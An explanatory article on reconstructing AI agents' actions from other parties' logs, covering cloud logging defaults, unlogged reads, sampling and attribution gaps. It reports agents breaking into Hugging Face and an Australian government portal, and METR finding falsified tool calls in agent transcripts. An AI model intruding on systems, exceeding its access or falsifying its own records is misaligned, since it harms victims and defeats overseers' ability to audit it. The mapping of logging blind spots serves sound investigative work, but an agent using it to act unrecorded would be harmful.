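# AI agent actions that leave no external record, and the limits of reconstructing them from other parties' logs

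## What other parties' records can show about an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model receives a task and picks a tool, such as a file reader, a web browser or a connection to a company's service. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. This loop can run for hours with nobody watching. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these programs already delete files, send messages and issue payments. When one does harm, somebody has to work out what it did.

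That work relies on logs. A log is a list to which a computer system adds an entry whenever an event of a chosen kind happens. Hardly any system logs every event, and somebody (often the vendor, through a default setting) decided what to leave out.

Evidence about an agent comes from agent-side records, kept by whoever builds or runs the agent, and environment-side records, kept by other parties on the systems the agent acted on or passed through. The richest agent-side record is the transcript, the stored sequence of the agent's prompts, outputs, tool calls and tool results. A counterparty is an organisation whose system the agent contacted, and whose logs an investigator would therefore ask for. If an agent downloads a file from a hospital's server, the agent's operator may hold a transcript containing the download command, and the hospital, as the counterparty, may hold a server log of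 the matching request.

### Why the transcript is not enough

In principle, an agent's own transcript should settle most questions, but a counterparty's log has nothing like it. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, by comparing copies of the disk made before and after each action. OpenClaw's transcript stores each tool call as a pair of entries. One holds the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier; the other repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and a timestamp. The transcript also contains the user's requests and as much of the model's reasoning as the model's provider releases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log more, including the plans that an agent considered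 and rejected. Without such records, a hospital can establish from its own log that someone fetched a file, but not whether the user asked for it.

An agent's transcript can be hard to obtain and hard to trust. A victim may not know who operated the agent. In July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI found evidence linking it to its own agents only on July 20. Until then Hugging Face had no confirmed operator to ask. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) instead describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company was lucky to have so many records, because its later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), traces the actions to logs retrieved from an outside machine that the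 agents had taken over.

An operator can limit what outsiders see even when everyone knows its identity. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, produced the fullest outside investigation of the OpenAI side, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates in scope, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the report, and the investigators could not query its infrastructure. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming and made no redactions important to the report's conclusions other than those the report flags. It also admits that its wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to have broad access after serious incidents. For now, an investigator with neither an invitation nor a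 legal power to compel disclosure may get nothing.

METR had access to the transcripts, but most of the roughly 1,300 it reviewed were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent history. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, so METR reconstructed those and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The missing times would matter even more to a counterparty, because the time of an action is often the quickest way to match a transcript to another party's log.

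METR could estimate how much was missing from its transcripts because it could compare them with a second record, the messages that agents had left for one another on an internal server meant for software packages. It drew 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on that message board during the week in question. The comparison is a good one, but OpenAI ran the server as well as the agents, and a company that wanted to withhold one record could have withheld the other.

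An agent under suspicion may be able to alter its own record. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript shows one command but the machine ran another. Every case METR found was a small test and easy to spot, so the estimate does not mean that 7% of the record is false. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory, on the machine where the agent runs commands, so an agent that the user has not confined may be able to edit them directly. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in OpenClaw's runtime logs but not in the transcript. This check only works for recent calls, because OpenClaw's clean-up routine deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours.

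A counterparty's log usually sits out of the agent's reach, and that independence is the main reason to want it. (The reason weakens when the agent gains administrator's rights on the counterparty's system, as OpenAI's agents did on part of Hugging Face's.)

### Five conditions

An action is recoverable from outside only if all of the following hold.

1. Contact: the action reached a system that another party runs.
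2. Recording: that system generated a record of the action.
3. Selection: the logging system kept the record, and did not drop it or sample it out. Sampling means keeping a record of only a fraction of events.
4. Survival: the record still exists when someone comes looking for it.
5. Attribution: something in the record, or in another record that matches it, ties the action to this agent.

Each gap in an outside reconstruction occurs because one of these conditions fails. Contact fails when an action stays on the agent's own machine. Recording fails when the default settings don't log a read, or when an agent acts through a service that keeps no logs. Selection fails in high-traffic systems that store one request in a hundred, and survival fails when retention periods (the time a system keeps an entry before deleting it) are short. Attribution fails when an agent works through a relay service,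 a third party that fetches or forwards things on its behalf, because the target's log contains the relay's address.

An action can be recovered only if all five conditions hold, so modest losses at each one compound. If p1 is the chance that an action makes contact, p2 is the chance that the system records it given contact, and so on, then the chance of recovering the action is p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5. If each probability were 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 0.59, and an investigator would lose about four actions in ten.

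Real losses are less evenly spread than that, and in some ways worse. If someone leaves a logging option off, the log is missing every read rather than a random tenth of them, and it can still look orderly and complete. Random sampling at least leaves some entries from which an investigator can see that reads were taking place.

Whether another party's log entries still exist when they are needed depends on how quickly someone notices the agent's action. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on June 18, 2026, and the agency concerned, Services Australia, received notice 84 days later, on September 10. If the agency had kept the relevant log for only 60 days, the entries would have been deleted more than three weeks before it had a reason to look for them.

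Attributing an action to an agent usually requires records from both sides. According to the same article, agents often work through shared accounts or tokens borrowed from a user, so the counterparty's log names the account or the user rather than the agent. In the Hugging Face case, matching details from both companies established the link more firmly than either company's records could have alone. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

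Even when all five conditions are met, the resulting log entry may be a poor account of what happened. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, from fidelity, whether an entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. In their example, a log records that an agent queried a database but omits both the query and the data returned. Its coverage is good, but an investigator can learn very little from it.

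### An agent reads forty files

In a hypothetical case, a consultant gives an agent access to a client's cloud storage bucket, a named container for files. The agent lists the bucket's contents and reads 40 files. It writes a summary to a file on the consultant's laptop, sends the summary to an outside website through a relay service, and then changes one setting on the bucket so that a second account can open it. Counting each read separately, the agent has taken 44 actions. Three weeks later, the client finds passages from its files on the website and checks its logs, which it has left on the default settings.

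Cloud providers distinguish between operations on a resource and operations on its contents, and what the client finds depends on that distinction. *WKLD.07*, a security guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that its audit log, CloudTrail, captures management events by default. These events create, modify or delete resources, and do not include reads or writes of individual files in a bucket. The log therefore shows the change of setting but not the 40 reads. Google Cloud always logs configuration changes, and customers cannot switch this off, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*.

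It is less clear whether a default log would include the listing. The listing creates, modifies and deletes nothing, which suggests that the log would omit it, but each provider has its own rules for classifying requests. For example, AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* describes a query about a single file that CloudTrail treats like an action on the whole bucket, because the query checks the bucket's configuration. An investigator therefore has to look up how the provider classifies the exact operation.

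| Step | Who could hold an outside record | In that party's default log? | Condition at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the bucket's contents | The client | Doubtful; depends on how the provider classes the request | Recording |
| Read 40 files | The client | No | Recording |
| Write a summary on the laptop | Nobody | No | Contact |
| Send the summary through a relay service | The relay service and the website | Perhaps; the website's log would point to the relay | Recording at the relay, attribution at the website |
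| Change one setting | The client | Yes | Survival and attribution still have to hold |

If the listing is missing too, which is doubtful, the client has a record of one action out of 44, or about 2%. That record is also misleading, because a changed setting looks like a configuration mistake. The client might reasonably conclude that somebody opened the bucket by accident and that strangers then found the files. That conclusion would be wrong even though every log entry was accurate, because the agent had read all 40 files before it changed the setting.

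If the client had switched on logging for individual files, it would have records of 41 or 42 of the 44 actions. The entries would identify the files but not what the agent took from each, and they would carry the consultant's name if the agent had used the consultant's credentials. The client would still have no record of the summary on the laptop, because it can't log activity on someone else's machine. To reconstruct that step, the investigator needs the transcript or the laptop.

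### Three different kinds of "nothing"

If the client's investigator reports "no record" of the 40 reads, this could mean that the agent never read the files, that the logs contain no record of the reads, or that a search found none. If the agent never read the files, no genuine record of the reads exists, and if no record exists, no search will find one. But a search can miss a record that exists, and an agent can read files without leaving a record.

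In the storage example, an investigator can fail to find a record of files the agent read for two reasons. With default settings, no record exists. With file-level logging switched on, the records exist, but AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear* explains that they never show up in CloudTrail's Event history, the obvious place to look, and that customers must query the underlying logs to see them. An investigator who checks only the Event history will find nothing and may report that in good faith.

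Gaps in the record can remain ambiguous even with better instruments. Nian and colleagues propose a measure of how many phases of an agent's run appear in the record, but acknowledge that it alone cannot distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that left no record. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, and describe this as an open problem.

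In the meantime, it helps to word findings carefully. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident says that agents had planted a substituted software image in an internal store, and that the company "found no evidence" that another workload had pulled or run it. The quoted phrase describes the result of a search. To conclude that no other workload ran the image, a reader would also have to know that the relevant systems log such events and that the logs still existed when OpenAI looked.

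## Reads that are not logged by default

In the storage example, the agent read 40 files and changed one setting, but the client's default log recorded only the change. This result is common, and vendors chose such defaults long before AI agents existed, for reasons that made sense at the time.

### Why systems record changes and skip reads

The usual reason for not logging reads is their volume. Programs read a typical file far more often than they rewrite it, and storing each log entry costs money. Google Cloud leaves most of its read logs off because they can grow very large. In AWS's encryption-key service, routine requests to encrypt, decrypt or generate a key typically make up more than 99% of events, according to AWS's *Logging management events*.

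A log of changes is also more useful than a log of reads to the people who run a system. If a website stops working after somebody edits a firewall rule, the administrator wants to know who edited it and what the rule was before. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, writes changes to a journal before it alters the stored data, so that it can rebuild the data after a crash. It doesn't need a record of queries that only read data for this purpose, because they leave nothing to rebuild.

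These priorities are backwards for an investigator, who needs a log entry far more for a read than for a change. A change often leaves evidence in the thing that was changed. For example, the client could see that a second account has access to its bucket even without a log. A file looks the same after someone reads it, so a log entry is often the only outside evidence of the read.

### How AWS separates the two

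If the client keeps its files in S3, Amazon's storage service, the changed setting is a management event. Requests that act on a file, including downloads, uploads and deletions, are data events, which CloudTrail logs only if the customer enables it. If the agent had deleted all 40 files, the default log would not have recorded the deletions either.

The rule that systems log changes but not reads is therefore only approximate, and it also has exceptions among reads, some of which are logged by default. CloudTrail counts some reads as management events, such as requests to describe the customer's virtual machines. AWS also logs every operation in Secrets Manager, its service for storing passwords and keys. An agent that fetches a database password from Secrets Manager leaves a record, but if it reads the same password from a text file in a bucket, it leaves none unless the customer has switched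 on data events.

To log reads, the customer sets up a trail, a standing instruction to deliver chosen events to a storage location. The customer has to add each type of resource to the trail and choose reads, writes or both. The trail can cover every bucket, or only files whose names begin with certain characters. In an example from AWS's *Logging data events*, a trail that records only writes to a group of images logs the deletion of an image but not a download from the same group. The owner of that trail could truthfully say that data events were on, so an investigator also needs to ask which buckets the trail covered, whether it included reads, and when the customer set it up, because a new trail does not recover earlier unlogged reads.

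AWS advises customers to log data events for any bucket that holds sensitive data, but customers must turn on this logging themselves and pay for every event ($0.10 per 100,000, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*).

According to AWS, data events now cover all the main types of S3 storage (general purpose, directory, table and vector buckets). But basic selectors, an older method of choosing which events to log, work only for files in general purpose buckets, tables in one of AWS's databases, and functions (pieces of code that AWS runs on demand). Directory buckets need the newer advanced selectors, so a customer that moves files from a general purpose bucket to a directory bucket can lose its record of reads without changing any logging settings.

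Some S3 requests never appear in CloudTrail, however the customer configures it. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* lists requests with invalid credentials, requests that S3 redirects to another address, and requests that the policy on a private network connection refuses. All of these requests failed, so their absence does not hide a successful read, but an investigator cannot use CloudTrail to find out whether an agent attempted them. S3's server access logs, a separate product that the customer has to switch on, record requests with invalid credentials but not those refused on private connections.

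If the consultant and the client in the example each have an AWS account, CloudTrail can deliver a record of each read to both the account that made the request and the account that owns the bucket. Each account receives the record only if its own trail covers the bucket. A client with no record of the 40 reads should therefore ask the consultant, who may have one. CloudTrail doesn't deliver a record to any other account, even one with access to the bucket.

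The agent's operator, and perhaps the agent itself, controls the account that holds the consultant's copy. When S3 refuses a request, AWS also sometimes redacts or omits the entry in the requester's log. The owner's copy can lack detail too. For example, if the requester shares a file with somebody by email address, the owner's log shows that the requester changed the file's permissions but not who received access.

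Even a default log can hold indirect evidence of reads. If the client has encrypted its files with keys held in AWS's key service, S3 may have to call that service when somebody opens a file. AWS classes those calls as management events and includes them in a trail by default, although a customer can filter them out. This evidence is incomplete, because the standard encryption on new S3 files uses keys that S3 manages itself and produces no such entries. An optional cost-saving setting also lets S3 reuse one key for many files, so the number of calls no longer matches the number of reads. Still, an investigator who finds a burst of decryption calls under the agent's credentials can tell that there was activity and when it happened.

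### What other vendors leave out

Google Cloud divides its logs slightly differently. Its Data Access logs cover reads of configuration as well as reads and writes of customers' data. They are off by default for almost every service, with the main exception being BigQuery, a service for analysing large datasets. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* classes listing the files in a bucket as a data read. In the storage example, it was unclear whether the agent's listing would be logged, but on Google Cloud the default log would omit it along with the 40 reads.

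Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that customers turn on Data Access logs by service and by type of access. Even then, Google's audit logs do not track access to public files. When a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's own console, Google logs the download but removes the user's email address and IP address. Google suggests using its separate storage usage logs for these cases. Google's ordinary log-viewing role does not include permission to see Data Access logs, so an investigator with only that role could find no reads, even if they were logged, and report that there were none.

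Google runs servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Google records calls to these servers in Data Access logs, which the customer has to turn on. A company that keeps the default settings could therefore connect an agent to its cloud data through these servers and have no audit record of what the agent read there.

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, doesn't collect its detailed logs, called resource logs, by default either. The customer must create a diagnostic setting that specifies which logs to keep and where to send them. Azure's file storage logs reads under the category StorageRead, and Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* shows that each entry includes the file's path.

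Without any setup, Azure keeps minute-by-minute totals of requests to a storage account and data leaving it. The customer can break these metrics down by type of operation and by how the requester signed in. In the storage example, a client on Azure might see about 40 extra file reads in a few minutes, even with resource logs off. The totals wouldn't identify the files or the reader, and on a busy account 40 reads could disappear into the normal traffic. But a client with a quiet account would know that more had happened than the change to the setting.

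An agent that works on code in a GitHub repository usually begins by cloning the repository, which copies all of it, or by fetching recent changes. In 2021, GitHub's *Audit Log Git events and REST API are generally available* announced that Enterprise Cloud customers could access records of these Git events. According to GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*, customers cannot search for particular Git events in the audit log's web interface and must export them instead. GitHub keeps the events for only seven days. The export includes clones but omits events that begin in a web browser or through GitHub's programming interfaces, so it does not show when an agent opens a repository's files one at a time through a programming interface.

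Larger customers can close part of that gap with streaming, which continuously copies the log to storage they control. GitHub's *Level up monitoring and reporting for your enterprise* (2023) described a public beta that added API requests for private and internal repositories to the stream. Like a new AWS trail, a stream carries only activity that occurs after the customer enables it, according to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*.

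PostgreSQL has a logging setting that explicitly prioritizes changes over reads. Of its four values, the default records no statements, the second records changes to the database's structure, and the third also records changes to the data. Only the fourth, which records every statement, includes SELECT, the command that reads data. An administrator can use this setting to log every change without logging reads, but not to log reads alone. The pgAudit add-on can log reads alone.

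| System | Date of documentation | Default for reads | Switch | Plan or licence | Does the record name the item read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | Live page | Off | Data events on a trail | Any account; fee per event | Yes, the file |
| Google Cloud Storage | Live page | Off | Data Access logs | Any project; log charges may apply | Yes, the file, unless it is public |
| Azure Blob Storage | Live page | Off, apart from totals | Diagnostic setting for StorageRead | No special plan; export costs extra | Yes, the file |
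| Microsoft 365 mail | May 2026 | On for E3 and E5 licences | Mailbox audit settings | Audit (Standard) | The message, or only the folder when a program syncs |
| GitHub clone and fetch | 2021 announcement; 2024 guide to streaming | Recorded, for export | Streaming, to keep a longer record | Enterprise Cloud | The repository |
| PostgreSQL SELECT | Live manual | Off | Statement logging set to "all", or pgAudit | Free; needs administrator's rights | The query, but not the rows |

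An investigator needs to know which logging settings were in force on the day an agent acted. Vendors revise their online documentation in place, so a page read today may not describe those settings. The settings can change a lot, as they have for mail.

### Mail reads and the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, can record a MailItemsAccessed event when somebody opens a message or a mail program downloads one. Until 2024, only some customers received these events. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, told investigators that the events required Audit (Premium), which came only with certain licences. Other mailbox records could point to messages that an intruder had handled in some other way, but gave a limited view.

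In the spring of 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens and read mail at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. According to a 2024 review by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, the State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for the premium logs and had built its own alert on MailItemsAccessed events. The alert fired in June 2023, and the department reported the activity to Microsoft.

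A victim on a cheaper licence could not have done the same. Even if its logs contained everything that licence recorded, they might hold no trace of an intruder who only opened messages. The victim depended on Microsoft to tell it that anyone had been in its mailboxes, and even then it could not work out from its own records which messages the intruders had opened.

Missing read records have legal as well as investigative consequences. Microsoft warns that organisations may face regulatory fines, for example over US health data, unless they can prove that an intruder did not reach sensitive information. Without read records, an organisation can't prove this even when it is true.

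Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to give the events to customers with standard licences, but the change was slow to arrive. Practical 365's *Microsoft's Glacial Progress to Improve Purview Audit* (2023) reported that October that the necessary updates would not ship until June 2024. Microsoft's *MC711333*, a notice to administrators, scheduled a preview for March 2024 and a full release that would finish in mid-September. Some standard customers had the events by May.

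The right licence did not guarantee the records, because logging also depended on each mailbox's audit settings. Office 365 for IT Pros (2023), a publication for Microsoft administrators, advised them to check that auditing was on for every mailbox and to add the MailItemsAccessed event themselves. Its *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) welcomed the events but objected that administrators still had to make sure each mailbox had the correct settings. By May 2026, Microsoft's documentation described MailItemsAccessed as part of Audit (Standard) and on by default for users with E3 and E5 licences, two of its main business plans. For an incident between 2023 and 2025, an investigator should check the individual mailbox rather than rely on the licence.

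When mail access is logged, the detail recorded depends on how the reader got the mail. Microsoft distinguishes "bind" access, when somebody opens a single message, from "sync" access, when a desktop version of Outlook copies a batch of mail to a computer. Bind records identify each message, but sync records identify only the folder, so Microsoft tells investigators to assume that an intruder who synced a folder obtained everything in it. The intruder can then read the copied mail offline, and Exchange Online will have no record of that reading.

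An agent normally reads mail through a programming interface rather than desktop Outlook, and Microsoft records sync operations only for desktop Outlook, so agents should mostly produce the more informative kind of record. However, Microsoft combines accesses within a two-minute window into one entry, and drops repeat accesses to the same message within an hour if details such as the network address and session are the same. An investigator can therefore tell which messages an agent opened, but not reliably how many times.

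A cap on these records may matter more for agents than it did for people. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Report MailItemsAccessed Audit Events* (2020) described the limit: if a mailbox produced more than 1,000 bind events in 24 hours, Exchange Online stopped recording them for the next 24. An older version of Microsoft's guidance, *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts*, put the share of mailboxes that reached the cap at under 1%. That figure describes an environment in which most readers were people. An agent that opened one message a second would pass 1,000 in about 17 minutes. If it kept going at that rate for the following day, it would open another 86,400 messages without a record, and the log would hold a little over 1% of the total. (The rate is only an illustration.)

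Microsoft's May 2026 guidance does not mention the cap. Microsoft may have removed it, but the omission doesn't establish that, so an investigator examining a busy mailbox should check whether the cap still applies. Its effect would be recognisable in the log. Because the cap applied only to bind events, the log would show roughly 1,000 of them, then none for a day, while records of sent and deleted messages continued as usual.

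### Reads through a shared account or an assistant

Even a log that records every read may name only an account, not the agent using it. If a company runs twenty agents through one service account (an account for software rather than a person), the log will attribute all their reads to that account. Similarly, many web applications sign in to their database under one name for all users, so the database log shows the application but not the customer or agent whose request led to the query.

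How much an investigator can recover depends on the type of credential. In Azure, the log identifies a requester who signs in with a personal or application identity. If the requester uses the storage account's shared key instead, the log contains only a hash of the key, a fixed code computed from it. An investigator can use the hash to tell that two reads used the same key, but not which of the people or programs with that key made them.

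AWS logs can provide more information about which agent made a read, if the agent's operator has planned for it. Companies often give software a role, a temporary identity that several users or programs can take on, and the CloudTrail entry includes the role and a label for the session. The client can tell one agent's reads from another's if each agent has its own label, but probably not if they all share one.

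When one Google service calls another inside Google's network, the log replaces the caller's network address with the word "private", even if a user's request triggered the call, so the log may not show where the request came from. Google Cloud Storage does let the requester attach up to four labels of its own to each request, and copies them into the log. An operator could use a label to identify the agent and the task, which would make it much easier to match the entry to a transcript. But because the requester writes the label, an investigator should treat it as a claim by the agent's side, not as independent evidence.

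An AI assistant may not open a file when a user asks about it. Many assistants instead search an index, a prepared copy of the text in an organisation's documents. The indexing software read the original files earlier, under its own account, so when the assistant answers from the index, the file store has no new read to log. The user or agent still receives the contents, so the assistant must be set up to record which documents it drew on.

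Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can answer questions from an organisation's files and mail, is supposed to record in an audit log which files it accesses. In August 2025 Zack Korman, a security researcher at Pistachio, reported that Copilot could sometimes give a user information from a file without the log showing that it had accessed the file. Korman had told Microsoft in July, and Microsoft fixed the fault in August. He criticised Microsoft for not planning to tell customers about it.

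The fix did not add entries for reads that had already gone unrecorded. An organisation investigating Copilot activity from before mid-August 2025 can rely on the entries it finds, but cannot conclude from a missing entry that Copilot did not use a file. It may not know this if it never heard about the fault. The log could have been incomplete even if an administrator had chosen every correct setting, because the fault was not caused by default settings.

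### What a logged read leaves out

Suppose a hospital has turned on full statement logging in PostgreSQL, and an agent queries the database for all patients on ward 7. The log contains the query, the time and the account, but not the patients' names. Those depended on who was on the ward at that moment, so the same query a week later would return different names.

The hospital may be able to reconstruct what the query returned if it can restore a backup to the minute the query ran. It would have to rerun the query with the agent's permissions at the time, since some databases show different rows to different accounts. Without such a backup, it can only estimate. An optional pgAudit setting logs the number of rows, so the hospital can at least tell whether the agent saw 12 patients or 12,000.

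Records of file reads are usually easier to interpret because each entry identifies a specific file. If that file has changed since, the investigator needs the version that existed at the time of the read. For some operations, including downloads, a CloudTrail entry may also include the number of bytes that S3 sent. If S3 sent far fewer bytes than the file contains, the agent probably requested only part of the file or the transfer broke off.

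Even a logged download does not establish what the model read. An agent's software can download a 300-page document, search it for one phrase and pass a single paragraph to the model. The counterparty's log would show the same full download if the model had received the whole document. Microsoft likewise cautions that Exchange Online records access to a message even when there is no sign that anyone read it. The distinction may not matter much to a privacy regulator, because the data left the system. But an investigator trying to explain the agent's actions needs to know what reached the model, and only the transcript records that directly.

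## Logs that keep only part of the traffic

Even if the client in the storage example had switched on every log its provider offers, those logs could still be missing some of the 40 reads. A logging system may record only a random sample of events, merge many events into one summary, fail to deliver some records, or drop records when it is too busy. Each kind of loss leaves a different gap, so an investigator needs to know which applies.

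### Random samples

Computers send data over a network in packets, small pieces that usually hold no more than about 1,500 bytes. A busy router handles too many packets to log them all, so it records a sample. Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate*, updated in May 2026, suggests recording between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 packets on a network with medium traffic, and as few as 1 in 4,000 on a busy one.

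If every packet has the same chance p of entering the sample, independently of the others, then the chance of missing any one packet is 1 − p, and the chance of missing all n packets is (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of sampling at least one packet is about 5% for 50 packets and about 95% for 3,000. The formula also applies to requests, file reads or anything else a system samples one at a time.

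| Number of events | Chance of catching at least one at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 7% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 53% |
| 12,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If a log samples a fraction p of events, an agent has to generate about 3/p events before the log has a 95% chance of including one. Packet sampling is therefore much better at catching large transfers than small ones. A 3-megabyte file takes about 2,000 packets, so sampling 1 packet in 1,000 would catch at least one of them about 87% of the time. A message that fits in a single packet, such as one containing a password, has a 0.1% chance of being sampled.

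Some cloud providers sample in two stages. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* describes a network log that first samples packets at a rate customers cannot set. Google then combines the sampled packets from each connection into log entries and keeps a fraction of those entries, by default 50% or 100% depending on which API the customer used to set up the log. At 50%, a short connection that produces a single entry has at most a 50% chance of being logged, however many packets it contained. If such a connection has 3,000 packets and the first stage samples 1 in 1,000, the second stage lowers its chance of being logged from about 95% to just under 50%.

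### How much happened, and to which files

A sample can also show roughly how much activity there was. If k events appear in a sample taken at rate p, the best estimate of the total is k/p. *VPC Flow Logs* (Sachs and Raz, 2025), a guide to the packet counts in Google's log, gives the example of five packets observed at an overall rate of 5%, which gives an estimate of 100. Google puts this estimate in the log entry, so an investigator who sees "100 packets" there is reading an estimate rather than a count.

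The error in such an estimate depends on how many packets the sample caught. Sachs and Raz put it at about 196 × √(1/c) percent, where c is the number of sampled packets, with 95% confidence. Five packets give an error of about 88%, so the true total in their example could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 188, though the formula is rough for samples this small. *Packet Sampling Basics*, by Phaal and Panchen, gives the example of a voice call that sends one packet a second for an hour, or 3,600 in all. A 0.25% sample would catch about nine of them, and estimates of the hourly total would range from roughly 1,200 to 6,000.

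Estimates improve as the traffic grows. For 10,000 reported packets, Sachs and Raz give an accuracy of 93% on a typical Google host and 46% on the busiest one in a thousand. For a million packets, the figures are 99% and 95%. Sampling therefore works well for network engineers, who mostly study large flows over long periods, but less well for an investigator, who is often interested in one small flow on one afternoon.

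A client can use a sample to estimate how many files an agent read, but not to list them all. If the client's system had logged one file request in ten, the client would expect to find about four of the agent's 40 reads. It could estimate from those four that the agent had made about 40 requests, but it couldn't identify the other 36 files. If the bucket held 500 files, those 36 could be any of the remaining 496. A client that had to notify the people whose data the agent had read would need to treat the whole bucket as exposed.

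### Summaries in place of events

AWS offers a similar log of network traffic for customers who run their own virtual machines. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each entry covers one flow, which is traffic between the same two addresses and ports using the same protocol. The interval is up to 10 minutes by default, but customers can choose one minute instead, and machines on AWS's newer Nitro hardware always use a minute or less. Each entry contains the addresses, the ports, the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times.

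Suppose the client had kept its 40 files on such a machine, and the agent downloaded all of them over a single connection in five minutes. The flow log could contain only one entry for the whole transfer, and even an exact byte count would not show whether the agent had taken 40 small files or one large one. If the agent had opened a new connection for each file, the log would probably contain 40 entries, because each connection normally uses a different port on the agent's side. An investigator could then compare the transfer sizes with the file sizes and might identify some of the files.

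Google's flow entries record the direction of packets but not which machine started the connection. Google also samples outgoing packets before it applies the customer's firewall rules, so an entry for outgoing traffic does not prove that the firewall let the packets out.

### Records that never arrive

S3's optional server access logging is designed to record each request, but AWS promises only to do its best to deliver the records. According to AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging*, most records arrive within a few hours, but some arrive much later or twice, and some never arrive. AWS describes losses and duplicates as rare, without giving a rate, and warns that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests".

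Rare losses would probably leave one or two of the 40 reads out of the log at worst. But S3 delivers records in batches, so a single failure might affect many neighbouring entries. Logging is even less reliable in the first hour after a customer turns it on, when S3 may record some requests and miss others. A customer that turns on logging because it suspects an agent is in its bucket could therefore get an incomplete record of the hour it cares about.

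AWS's billing reports are a partial check on its access logs because they can include requests that are missing from the logs. An investigator who finds more requests on the bill than in the log knows that the log is incomplete.

Losses under load are less random because, like those caused by the old cap on mail-access records, they begin when activity is heaviest. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, can send records of administrative requests to an outside service. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, it holds up to 10,000 records in a buffer by default and sends an average of no more than 10 batches a second, each with up to 400 records, for a maximum of 4,000 records a second. If many agents together generated 6,000 records a second, the buffer would fill in about five seconds (ignoring a small allowance for bursts), and Kubernetes would start to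 drop records.

When Kubernetes writes its audit records to a local file, by default it delays each response until it has processed the record. This protects the log, but an administrator who wants faster responses may choose a method that can lose records. An investigator should find out which method was in use.

Some systems at least indicate when records are missing. AWS's flow logs give an interval the status NODATA if there was no traffic, and SKIPDATA if AWS skipped some records because of an internal error or a capacity shortage. The SKIPDATA status doesn't reveal what the missing records contained, but it keeps an investigator from mistaking missing records for an absence of traffic.

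### Whole runs kept or lost

Many web services also keep traces. A trace follows one request through all the programs that handle it and consists of spans, one for each operation. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for producing traces, keeps every trace by default, according to its *General SDK Configuration*, but many operators choose to keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* recommends considering this from about 1,000 traces a second, and notes that high-volume systems commonly keep 1% of traces or fewer.

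The usual method is head sampling, which decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible. OpenTelemetry typically bases the decision on the trace's identifier, so it keeps or drops all of a trace's spans together. Suppose an agent's run of 500 actions belongs to a single trace. With event sampling at 1%, an investigator would expect to find about five scattered actions and would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. With trace sampling at 1%, the investigator would have a 1% chance of finding all 500 and a 99% chance of finding none.

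Both methods keep five actions on average. Event sampling is much better for detecting that the agent was there, but a whole trace, if it survives, is much better for reconstructing what the agent did. Whole-trace sampling also makes k/p nearly useless for estimating the number of actions in a single run. The estimate for this run would be 500/0.01, or 50,000 actions, if the sampler kept it, and zero otherwise.

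However, a counterparty may not record the run as one trace. If the agent's software does not pass along a shared identifier, the counterparty's system will probably start a new trace for each request. It then samples each request separately, so the result looks more like event sampling.

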